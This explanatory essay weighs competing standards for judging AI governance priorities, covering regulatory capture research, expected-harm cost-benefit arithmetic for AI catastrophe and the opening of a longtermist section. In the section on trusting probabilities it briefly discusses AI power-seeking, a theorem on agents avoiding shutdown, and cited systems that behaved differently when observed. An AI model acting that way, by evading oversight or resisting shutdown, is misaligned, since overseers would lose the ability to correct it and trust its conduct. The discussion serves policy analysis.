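# Competing standards for judging whether AI governance priorities are set rightly

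## Why does a charge of capture need a standard for AI priorities?

AI governance is the work of directing how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, regulators, technical standards, research institutes and grants. The bodies that do this work face more problems than they can handle at once. An AI system may reject a qualified job applicant because of her race, leak private data, or help someone write malware or design a pathogen, and many researchers fear that later systems will escape human control. An *AI governance priority* is the share of attention, staff, money or legal force that a body gives to one AI problem. A *priority shift* is a change in those shares.

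Public bodies and funders set AI priorities through ordinary decisions about staff, time and money. A government institute with forty engineers has to decide how many of them test whether models help people make biological weapons, and how many test hiring software for discrimination. A parliamentary committee with time for only one AI bill before an election may finish one on the safety of the largest models and delay one on faked videos. A research funder splits a fixed sum between methods for keeping advanced systems under control and studies of people who lost welfare benefits because of a faulty algorithm. Even if a body never discusses its priorities, anyone can see them in its budget and payroll.

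When the shares change, some people call it capture, meaning roughly that a special interest has bent policy to its own ends, and others call it a correction. Often they disagree less about what happened than about what the shares should have been. Five standards for judging this recur in their arguments. Under the expected-harm standard, priorities are right when each unit of resource prevents the most harm to people alive now, with every harm weighted by its probability. The longtermist standard applies the same test but also counts the interests of all future generations. Under the procedural standard, a priority is right when a body with authority has set it through a fair, public and revisable process. The representation standard requires that the people a priority affects have a voice in setting it, on some views in proportion to their stake. The rights standard puts stopping and remedying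 violations of present people's rights ahead of achieving larger total benefits.

People sometimes accuse an institute of capture without committing to any of these standards. The scholarly literature on capture, most of which is not about AI, explains why such an accusation is incomplete.

### The definition and its three tests

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call regulation captured when, in its wording or its enforcement, it keeps moving away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, and does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Carpenter is a political scientist and Moss a historian of economic policy. They wrote after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, when commentators seemed to find captured agencies everywhere. Carpenter and Moss thought most of these charges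 rested on a good story and thin evidence. In their view anyone who claims capture ought to do the following:

1. Provide a defeasible model of the public interest.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the special interest.
3. Show that the special interest acted with the intent of producing the shift, and effectively enough that it plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

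Many familiar charges of capture fail the requirement of intent and action. An industry may benefit from a rule because of bureaucratic drift, coincidence or mistakes, or because a rule that serves the public also serves the industry. Evidence of motive doesn't prove capture either. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested lawyer expected them to.

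The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled the entry of airlines into the US market until its abolition, comes closest in their view to meeting all the requirements, but even there they judge that "the proof remains elusive" on the airlines' intent and action. People who make the charge in public are seldom this careful. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in the Alpena News, gives the airlines' control of the Board as a plain example of capture and adds that in forty years the Board never approved a new trunk carrier, that is, a new airline for the main routes. That record is decent evidence about outcomes, but it doesn't show who produced them or whether they did so on purpose.

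Officials can absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary without any bribe or threat. James Kwak, a contributor to the same volume, calls this cultural capture. It is a harder case, and it matters more for AI. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to it as to other kinds of capture. A change in the intellectual climate counts only if it harms the public and stems from deliberate efforts by firms to shape that climate for private benefit. A shift in AI priorities may well begin as a change in what experts worry about, so under this rule a critic has to show both where the new worry came from and that acting on it harmed the public.

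The definition uses "industry" as shorthand. Carpenter and Moss note that labour unions can distort regulation too, and that some activists may value safety or the environment more than the public does. By the same reasoning, a foundation that pays for research on human extinction, or a civil-rights group that wants audits of hiring software, could in principle capture an AI institute as a company that sells models could. In each case, the source of the money doesn't show whether capture has occurred.

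### A benchmark that someone could prove wrong

Accusers most easily skip the demand for a model of the public interest, which concerns their own commitments. Carpenter and Moss mention two established ways of measuring the public interest. One is by the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or their elected representatives. The other is by welfare economics, which weighs a policy's gains and losses for everyone it affects. They decline to choose between the two and ask only that the accuser offer some defeasible model.

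They call an account "defeasible" if it meets two conditions. It must be possible for the account to be false, which rules out tautologies and empty phrases. It must also be open to defeat by persuasive argument, since nobody can be certain of a value claim about the common good. "AI policy should serve the people" fails because a defender of any allocation could endorse it. "A safety institute should put its engineers where they will prevent the most deaths over the next ten years" passes. A critic can argue that ten years is too short, or that an institute should care about lost liberty as well as lost life. If the critic accepts the principle, both sides can look for data on where engineers would prevent the most deaths. A *public-interest benchmark* for AI priorities is a stated and contestable account of this kind, against which people can test a charge of capture.

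Leaving the choice of measure open is sensible in a book about evidence, and it lets scholars of different politics use the same tests. But whoever applies the tests must then choose a measure, and the choice can change the verdict. If a majority repeatedly votes for a rule whose costs exceed its benefits, an industry that gets the rule repealed has captured policy by the measure of votes and improved it by the measure of welfare. The first measure resembles the procedural standard and the second resembles the expected-harm standard, so together they leave out rights, future people and the special claims of those affected. Carpenter and Moss quote James Madison, who in 1787 defined a faction as a group whose shared passion or interest runs against "the rights of other citizens" or against the community's "permanent and aggregate interests". A vote count or a sum of present welfare seems unlikely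 to cover everything in that definition.

### The step that the record cannot settle

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches the same difficulty by considering how capture could be proved. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, he breaks most conceptions of capture into three steps: industry actors influence policymakers, they benefit privately from it, and the overall public interest suffers. Each step is hard to demonstrate for different reasons.

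In an invented case, a company that builds large models lobbies an institute that employs forty engineers. Some months later, the institute moves ten of them from testing hiring software to testing whether models help people make weapons. An investigator can observe the lobbying, but it influenced the institute only if the institute would not otherwise have moved the engineers, and the director may have planned the move all along. The investigator therefore has to estimate what would have happened without the lobbying.

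Private benefit is also hard to judge. The company may sell hiring tools and benefit from the lighter scrutiny, while its flagship model now faces more tests. Coglianese gives the example of an industry that persuades a regulator to weaken a standard, so that firms pay billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The industry is better off than under the stricter standard but worse off than with no regulation, so whether it has "benefited" depends on the baseline.

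These are practical obstacles, and the investigator might get past them with enough emails, minutes and accounts. She still couldn't tell from those records whether the ten engineers were more useful where they were. Two people could accept every fact in the file and disagree. Someone who ranks problems by expected harm may think the move overdue, if an attack with an engineered pathogen would kill enough people to outweigh its low probability. Someone who puts applicants already wronged by hiring software first will think it indefensible. Coglianese uses costs to make the general point that the public may have lost nothing if industry pressure stopped a regulator from imposing burdens grossly out of proportion to the benefits. Partly because they make different value choices, people on the left tend to see capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, while people on the right tend to see it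 in strict laws that burden small firms and newcomers.

People who allege capture may gain by not stating a standard. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's volume, argues that a charge of capture lets the accuser avoid explaining why a policy fails the public, since anyone who defends the policy can be dismissed as a tool of special interests. Wallach is hostile to the revival of capture theory and overstates the problem a little, because Carpenter and Moss wrote their tests to prevent it. But Wallach finds the same fault in a chapter of their own book, where the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee studied rulemaking at the US Department of Transportation. Yackee inferred capture from an industry's heavy involvement and consistent influence, without an explicit account of the public good. Wallach objects that such data look the same whether business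 has corrupted the regulator or simply won the argument.

### Who calls a process captured

Yackee later studied who alleges capture. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022), she asked interest groups that had taken part in making 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents whether they would call the process captured. Drawing on psychological research on self-serving bias, she hypothesized that policy losers apply the label more readily than winners. She gave the groups a common definition so that their answers would not differ merely because they used the word in different senses.

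Groups engaged in the same rulemaking still disagreed about whether it had been captured, and a group that had achieved its policy goals was less likely to say it had. Yackee raises the possibility that groups use the label strategically, to discredit a rule they dislike.

It is less clear how much this proves about bias. If an industry really had captured a rulemaking, we would expect the groups that lost to say so and the industry to deny it, which would produce the same association between losing and accusing. Whether the losers are self-serving or right, a count of accusations is a poor measure of capture because it depends on who won. The usual definition of capture, which Yackee cites, also failed to produce agreement. Under that definition, capture diverts a rule "away from the public interest", and two groups can accept this while disagreeing about what the public interest is. The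 study covers only one agency, which regulates food and medicine, but it would be surprising if participants in AI policy were more detached.

### Two studies of capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, cite Yackee when they question the sincerity of AI companies that complain of capture in ways that seem to suit their own business. They define capture as a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and results from industry influence exerted through particular mechanisms, of which they list fifteen. They then held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024, when nobody was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union. They approached no one who worked at the time for a company developing such systems.

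Agenda-setting came up as an important channel in 15 of the 17 interviews, ahead of direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). The interviewer had shown the experts a table of mechanisms and asked which mattered most, so the counts partly reflect the prompt. Still, agenda-setting bears most directly on priorities. It covers attempts to steer policy conversations towards some AI problems and away from others, and a company that succeeds can redirect staff and money without opposing any rule.

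Wei and colleagues do not say whether such steering harms the public. They asked each expert what goals AI regulation should serve in the public interest, and collected 14 distinct answers. Experts in 15 interviews agreed that regulation should try to prevent harm. Beyond that, they named different goals, including community empowerment, innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. One expert spoke of a "battle for the soul of AI regulation". Wei and colleagues call the goals contested and sometimes conflicting, and leave the question of which outcomes properly count as capture outside the scope of their article.

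This admission limits what Wei and colleagues can conclude. One of their examples of a captured outcome is regulation that makes suboptimal trade-offs between values such as safety and justice. Calling a trade-off suboptimal is a judgment about priorities, and it has no meaning until someone says what the optimum is. The interviews therefore show how industry can influence policy, but not whether the resulting policy is suboptimal. Most of the experts did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many worried about the level of industry influence. Wei and colleagues warn readers against claiming that the policy had been captured.

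In the other study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are far less reserved. They identify 27 mechanisms of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to act in the interest of corporations "rather than people". They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Twenty-five of the articles were chosen because they dealt with capture, from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two team members read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped in part on 44 and had nothing in common on 35. They then discussed the differences and agreed on final labels. The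 team found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles.

Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their figure of 249 counts reported conduct such as lobbying, private meetings and officials repeating industry talking points. Under Carpenter and Moss's tests, such conduct is not capture without a shift in policy, a cause and a benchmark. Yet Birhane and colleagues also conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's corrosive influence as an emergency, which is hard to support with a count of mechanisms alone. That conclusion also needs an account of the public interest, which they give but do not present as a premise.

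A reader can piece together the paper's standard from its introduction and conclusion. The introduction quotes the stated purpose of the EU AI Act, which includes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, along with democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Birhane and colleagues say that these aims reflect the wishes of the public, and cite surveys to support this. In one, 68% of respondents identified violations of privacy and civil rights as a risk, and in a British one, 72% said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. The conclusion adds that regulation should always put first the "core public values" for which governments bear responsibility. Once written down, this is a benchmark that is open to rebuttal, but it combines three different ones: what a legislature enacted, what people tell pollsters and what fundamental rights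 require. Combining them does no harm while all three agree. But the European Commission has since taken up calls to "simplify" the AI Act. If the EU lawfully amended the Act to weaken a protection, the enacted purpose would change but the right would not, and a critic who wanted to call the amendment capture would have to say which of the two counts.

The two studies also conflict on specific points. Wei's experts named innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty among the public-interest goals. Birhane and colleagues code the claim that regulation stifles innovation, appeals to competitiveness and complaints about inconsistent rules as narratives that rationalise capture. An official who says that a rule will drive firms abroad may be voicing a legitimate goal or adopting an industry framing, depending on the standard the reader applies. Part of the taxonomy does not depend on that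 choice. When a company disregards a privacy or labour law already in force, a legislature has set the standard, and the breach is wrong whatever one thinks about priorities. These breaches and strained readings of existing law form one of the largest groups in the data, and the argument is strongest there.

### Wrong priority, wrong route

Much of the confusion comes from treating two complaints as one. The first is that a priority is wrong because, measured against a stated benchmark, the body gives too much weight to one problem and too little to another. The second is that the body reached its priority improperly, through bribes, concealed evidence, conflicts of interest or privileged access. Either complaint can be true without the other, but capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense requires both a bad result and a special interest that deliberately brought it about.

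Coglianese points out that priorities go wrong without any capture when officials are lazy, short-sighted or incompetent. In *The limits of regulatory capture*, Heims (2025) traced how Britain's Financial Services Authority handled payment protection insurance, the product behind one of the largest mis-selling scandals in financial history. Industry pressure explained only part of the failure. The agency's concern for its reputation and its organisational blind spots explained the rest, and tighter lobbying rules would not have fixed those blind spots.

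The US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 oil spill, is a messier example. Some of its officials took bribes and excessive gifts from the firms they regulated. Wallach reports research by Christopher Carrigan, another contributor to the Carpenter and Moss volume, who found a broad public consensus behind the agency's preference for energy production, even though the corruption might suggest that the industry had bought it. The agency was following its mandate when it rushed to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf to development. If Carrigan is right, dismissing every corrupt official would probably have left the priority much as it was. His finding doesn't settle whether the priority was a good one, and judging it by what the majority wanted may well give a different answer from judging it by expected harm.

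The same two complaints appear in the current dispute over AI companies' warnings that their own products could be catastrophically dangerous. Some critics say the companies want to distract the public from nearer harms, or want rules that only a few large firms could satisfy. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without company ties are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. This is good evidence against a plot, but it bears much less on how many engineers an institute should assign to the problem, because whether a warning is sincere doesn't settle whether it is true. In the same survey, 72% wanted AI safety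 research to get more priority. That does bear on how effort should be divided, but it is the opinion of one profession, and how much weight it deserves depends again on the benchmark.

The standard also affects how cleanly a complaint about how a priority was chosen separates from a complaint about the priority itself. On the expected-harm standard, an official who takes a bribe but sends the money to the right problem has set the right priority, and the bribe is a separate wrong. On the procedural standard, a priority is right because of how it was chosen, so a critic can object to both the bribe and the priority without any view about where the engineers should work.

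## What follows from ranking AI harms by expected harm to people alive now?

Under the expected-harm standard, the director of an institute with forty engineers could in principle decide by arithmetic where they should work. For each possible piece of work she would estimate

*V* = (Δ*p* × *S*) / *C*

where Δ*p* is the amount by which the work lowers the probability of a harm, *S* is the size of that harm, and *C* is the cost in money or staff time. *V* is then the expected harm prevented per unit of resource. Her priorities are right when she could not prevent more harm by moving any engineer to a different problem.

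Many AI harms kill nobody and happen every week. She counts these cases and converts them into the unit she uses for deaths. Suppose a $2 million audit stops a benefits agency's faulty software from wrongly cutting off 1,000 people. Health economists often measure harm in quality-adjusted life-years, each equal to one year of life in full health. American analysts have long valued such a year at $50,000, and Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that updating this figure for inflation and growth alone would take it above $100,000. If months of debt and distress take the equivalent of a tenth of a healthy year from each claimant, then at $100,000 a year each wrongful cut-off counts as $10,000 of harm. The audit prevents $10 million of harm, or $5 for every dollar spent. The tenth is open to argument, but the same formula can be applied to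 harms other than death.

The formula counts how much action lowers the probability of harm, not the probability itself. Another engineer may therefore achieve little on a huge problem, because nobody knows how to reduce it or because other people are already doing the obvious work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides rare data on this difference. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause catastrophic harm within five years, first assuming business as usual and then assuming "pragmatic" mitigations. With mitigations, the estimate for competitive races between developers fell by about 10 percentage points, to 7%. The estimate for environmental harm was still 12% with mitigations, and its fall was not among the largest. Ranking problems by the risk that remains therefore puts environmental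 harm above racing, while ranking them by what action achieves would probably reverse the order. The data are rough, because Saeri and colleagues left the mitigations vague, so experts may have imagined different policies, and did not estimate what they would cost. They also point out that a higher risk has further to fall.

Much of the alarm about AI concerns total risk. Saeri and colleagues observe that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed national security professionals for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, and 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. A government may reasonably conclude from such findings that it should act, but it can't use them to decide which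 project to fund first.

### A cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley apply the standard to *catastrophic risk*, the chance of an event that kills or disempowers people on a very large scale. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They set future generations aside partly because they think no democracy could act on the longtermist argument.

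The probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and separately gave 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe. A constant risk of about 1.85% a decade compounds to 17% over a century. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, and each American's risk of dying in one this decade is 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the figure to about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

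Shulman and Thornley list what the government could fund, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. On those assumptions, it would save 181,500 American lives in expectation.

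Shulman and Thornley convert lives to dollars using the *value of a statistical life*, which US agencies derive from what people will pay, or give up in wages, for small reductions in their risk of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million, which makes the saved lives worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for a decade reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to present people is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions cautious. Their best guess is a fall in risk of 0.5 points, which raises the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. If they also use the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and discount at 3%, the ratio rises above 20.

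These ratios are for the whole package, and AI is a small part of it. The itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, of which nearly $300 billion would go on pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. To support the 0.1-percentage-point fall in risk, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast set of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible for $300 billion of pandemic defence, but advocates of AI safety funding can't apply the result to the AI spending alone.

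### The same steps for AI alone

The figures from here to the end of the table are new calculations from Shulman and Thornley's inputs. A 10% risk from AI over a century is about 1.05% a decade, and five-ninths of that is a 0.58% chance of death for each American over a decade.

If lowering the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to Americans alive today, the $10 billion for AI pays for itself once it lowers that risk by about 0.002 percentage points (1 in 52,000), or a fifth of 1% of the AI risk. To match the $5 of harm that the benefits audit prevented per dollar, it would have to remove about 0.9% of the AI risk. The table repeats the calculation with the probability cut by factors of 10 and 100.

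| AI catastrophe within a century | Within a decade | Each American's risk of death in a decade | Share of the risk $10bn must remove to cover its cost | Share it must remove to match the benefits audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | 0.58% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.056% | 1.9% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.010% | 0.0056% | 19% | 97% |

In the top row, AI is several times as dangerous to an American as the roads, where the risk of death is about 0.12% a decade, and safety work beats the audit if it removes even a hundredth of the risk from AI. In the bottom row, safety work would have to remove nearly all of that risk. People could reasonably disagree about the middle row, since a well-run programme might or might not remove a tenth of the risk. The last column is slightly biased against safety work because it assumes that audits would keep returning $5 per dollar up to $10 billion, even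 though the number of faulty benefits systems is limited.

The calculation is also biased in the other direction, because it counts every existential catastrophe as mass death. Ord's 10% is for *existential* catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential. People could permanently lose control of the world to AI systems without 5 billion of them dying. This difference matters a good deal for a standard that counts only harm to people alive now.

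### Which row do current estimates support?

Ord's estimate dates from 2020. Shulman and Thornley's other AI sources are a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith and a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was 5%. When the same team repeated the survey in 2023, the median was again 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The same paper reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question among people who had come to an event on the subject at Harvard.

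The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans, the figures are 1% and 10%.

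For a body planning the next few years, the 2030 figures matter more. A 1% risk in under five years is a higher annual rate than the top row's, while 0.08% is only a little above the middle row's. The same experts' estimates therefore correspond to different rows depending on how quickly AI improves. Their threshold is also far below 5 billion deaths, and they would presumably give lower estimates for 5 billion. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030 for a threshold of 800 million deaths. The low end of that range is close to the bottom row.

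Some people who build AI systems give much higher numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, about ten times the figure in the top row.

Saeri and colleagues' own estimates also look alarming. Their experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, assuming business as usual. But "catastrophe" means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At $7 million a life, a million deaths amount to $7 trillion, seventy times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the points on their scale may not be equivalent, and there is no single *S* to multiply by 21.5% in the formula.

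*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey with 4,260 responses from mid-2024. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, while 10.6% named malicious use and 4.5% bias. O'Donovan and colleagues offer this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives, and it does show that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry. But the percentages don't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher who put its probability at 5% could still worry most about criminals, and under the expected-harm standard even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would dominate the total.

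### Can anyone trust these probabilities?

There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the forecasts against. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Shulman and Thornley concede in a note that machine-learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly reworded questions.

Forecasters' records on easier questions don't help much. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July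 2025, and superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by then at 2.3%, experts at 8.6%. But accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so these results don't show that the more worried participants were right about the long run.

Others dispute the reasoning behind the numbers. One of the main arguments for catastrophic risk is that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it, and some will seek enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this conflates claims of very different strength. It is easy to accept that power would be useful for many goals, but it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with plenty of goals, but Thorstad also values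 fairness and other people's welfare, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught.

Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. They proved that, for most ways of assigning the rewards, the agent does best by keeping more options open, and being shut down closes off every option. Thorstad objects that we learn little about which rewards training will produce by counting the possible ones. If the designers added a large enough network of harmless states in which the agent could only count sheep, the theorem would imply that most agents prefer to go there and stay.

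These are good reasons to deny that the argument has proved its conclusion, but weaker reasons to put the probability near zero. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But a sensible answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a more powerful system would do, and Shulman and Thornley cite systems that learned to behave differently when observed. The critique also leaves out deliberate misuse of AI, where humans supply the motive. In a separate study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities.

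Thorstad wants the case for existential risk to be as strong as the policy interest it attracts. Shulman and Thornley would answer that their conclusion often requires only that the risk exceed some low value, and the table supports this for a modest budget. Even if the risk is 1% a century, spending $10 billion breaks even if it removes a fiftieth of the risk. Their answer is weaker when safety work has to compete with other good uses of the money, and it doesn't supply Δ*p*. Survey researchers often ask how likely catastrophe is but rarely ask how much a given team or law would reduce that likelihood. A body that doubts its work reduces the risk at all can't offset that doubt with a larger *S*.

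Better evidence could narrow this dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who reach opposite conclusions, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Podcast guests are a narrow group, and speakers often left their values unstated, so the study may understate moral disagreement. Still, many people in this dispute seem to share something like the expected-harm standard but use different numbers.

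### Harms that are easy or hard to count

The same formula can neglect measurable harms or favour them, depending on what evidence the analyst accepts. If she insists on records, she will favour harms that leave them. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and no similar count exists for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If she accepts subjective probabilities, she will favour preventing catastrophe instead. On Shulman and Thornley's values, ten engineers costing $3 million a year would match the benefits audit if they lowered the decade's risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 34 million. Any advocate can claim to have achieved a reduction that small, because no experiment could detect it.

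Harms such as lost privacy and weakened democratic norms rank low under both rules because they have no agreed price and no death toll. Saeri and colleagues included such harms in their scale but suspect that some experts focused on what was easy to quantify, such as money. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts named their top concerns, and twentieth when those with relevant expertise scored its severity.

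In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) suggest plotting all AI risks on one chart of likelihood against impact. Human extinction might be rated unlikely with very high impact, and discrimination extremely likely with lower impact. They acknowledge that some critics consider the measuring itself political, because choosing which risks to assess favours certain perspectives.

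The critics have a point about the choice, but an institute that refuses to quantify still has to assign each engineer to a project, and the weights implied by those assignments are harder to challenge. It would do better to hold both kinds of work to the same rules. The director could ask the weapons-testing team to name a result that would make a developer delay or change a model, and then check whether such results ever occur. She could ask the audit team how many wrongful decisions the agency would have reversed without the audit.

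Even someone who follows the formula strictly will often split the forty engineers between problems, because the first few people on a neglected problem tend to achieve more than the fortieth on a crowded one. Sætra and Danaher also want work on bias and extinction to proceed together, but their reason is that the response should match the level of risk. Because that principle bases effort on the total risk, following it could still put too many engineers on a large problem that they can't reduce.

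### Who bears the harm

A plain sum of harms doesn't reflect who suffers or who is responsible for reducing the risk. When software wrongly cuts off a claimant, a standard cost-benefit analysis offsets her lost payment against the treasury's gain, so only her hardship counts toward the total. The total would be the same if that hardship were spread thinly across a million comfortable people. O'Donovan and colleagues found that a large majority of AI researchers worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others. Saeri and colleagues' experts rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave most of the responsibility for reducing those risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

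Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts only Americans. Of 5 billion deaths, about 183 million would be American, less than 4%. Valuing all lives equally would make the benefit about 27 times as large. They mention lives saved abroad as a further reason to spend, but a standard that covers everyone alive now would include those lives in the main calculation.

A defender can partly answer the objection by giving more weight to harms that fall on the poor. If the analyst triples the weight on harm to benefits claimants for this reason, the audit's return rises from $5 to $15 per dollar. The $10 billion for AI safety would then have to remove nearly 3% of the risk to match that return in the top row of the table, and 29% in the middle row. Such weights can change the ranking, but they matter much less than the dispute over probability, which changes the comparison by a factor of 100.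 They also don't satisfy someone who objects to adding up harms at all because she thinks a wronged claimant is owed redress whatever the total.

### Capture as a loss of prevented harm

A critic who uses the expected-harm standard as a benchmark for capture has to show that a special interest deliberately moved resources to work that prevents less harm. If a company has lobbied the institute to move ten engineers from work on hiring software to weapons tests, she needs estimates of how much harm the engineers prevented before and after the move. She needs the same estimates if a company plays down catastrophic risk and the institute drops its weapons tests.

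In 2023 many AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sætra and Danaher report that the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called it regulatory interference and suggested that its real aim was to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act. According to Axios, some people took Hubinger's warning in 2026 for fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Shifting staff towards catastrophic risk could be a large gain if the top row of the table is right, whatever the motives of the people who urged it, but it would probably waste most of the staff's time if the bottom row is right.

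As long as credible estimates cover both rows, a critic can rarely establish the loss, so the charge will usually stay unproven however suspicious the lobbying looks. She has a better chance when a company has tampered with the estimates, for instance by hiding test results from the institute. An investigator who obtained those results could apply the institute's own method to them and see where the engineers would have gone.

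## What changes when future generations are counted?

The longtermist standard keeps the formula *V* = (Δ*p* × *S*) / *C* but expands *S*, the size of a harm, to include what later people will suffer and, on most versions, the good lives that would never be lived if humanity died out. For most AI problems, this increases *S* only slightly. A faulty benefits system, for example, hurts its claimants and perhaps their children, and the agency replaces it some years later. But *S* becomes enormously larger for the few problems that could end human history or permanently set its course.

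In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If only people alive now count, almost all of the harm lies in the difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

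### The argument in four steps

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) builds on Parfit's comparison to argue that preventing existential risks should be a global priority. These risks include threats to humanity's long-term potential as well as to its survival. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the broader thesis that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future.

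1. *The future may hold very many people.* Humanity has over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion. Bostrom supposes that a billion people at a time could live here sustainably for that billion years. At a hundred years a life, this makes 10¹⁶ lives, over a million for each person alive now.
2. *Future people count equally.* Bostrom assumes that the value of a life does not depend on when it occurs, or on whether the person already exists. These are separate claims. Someone may agree that a child born in 2200 matters as much as a child born today, and still deny that anything is lost if the child never comes to exist.
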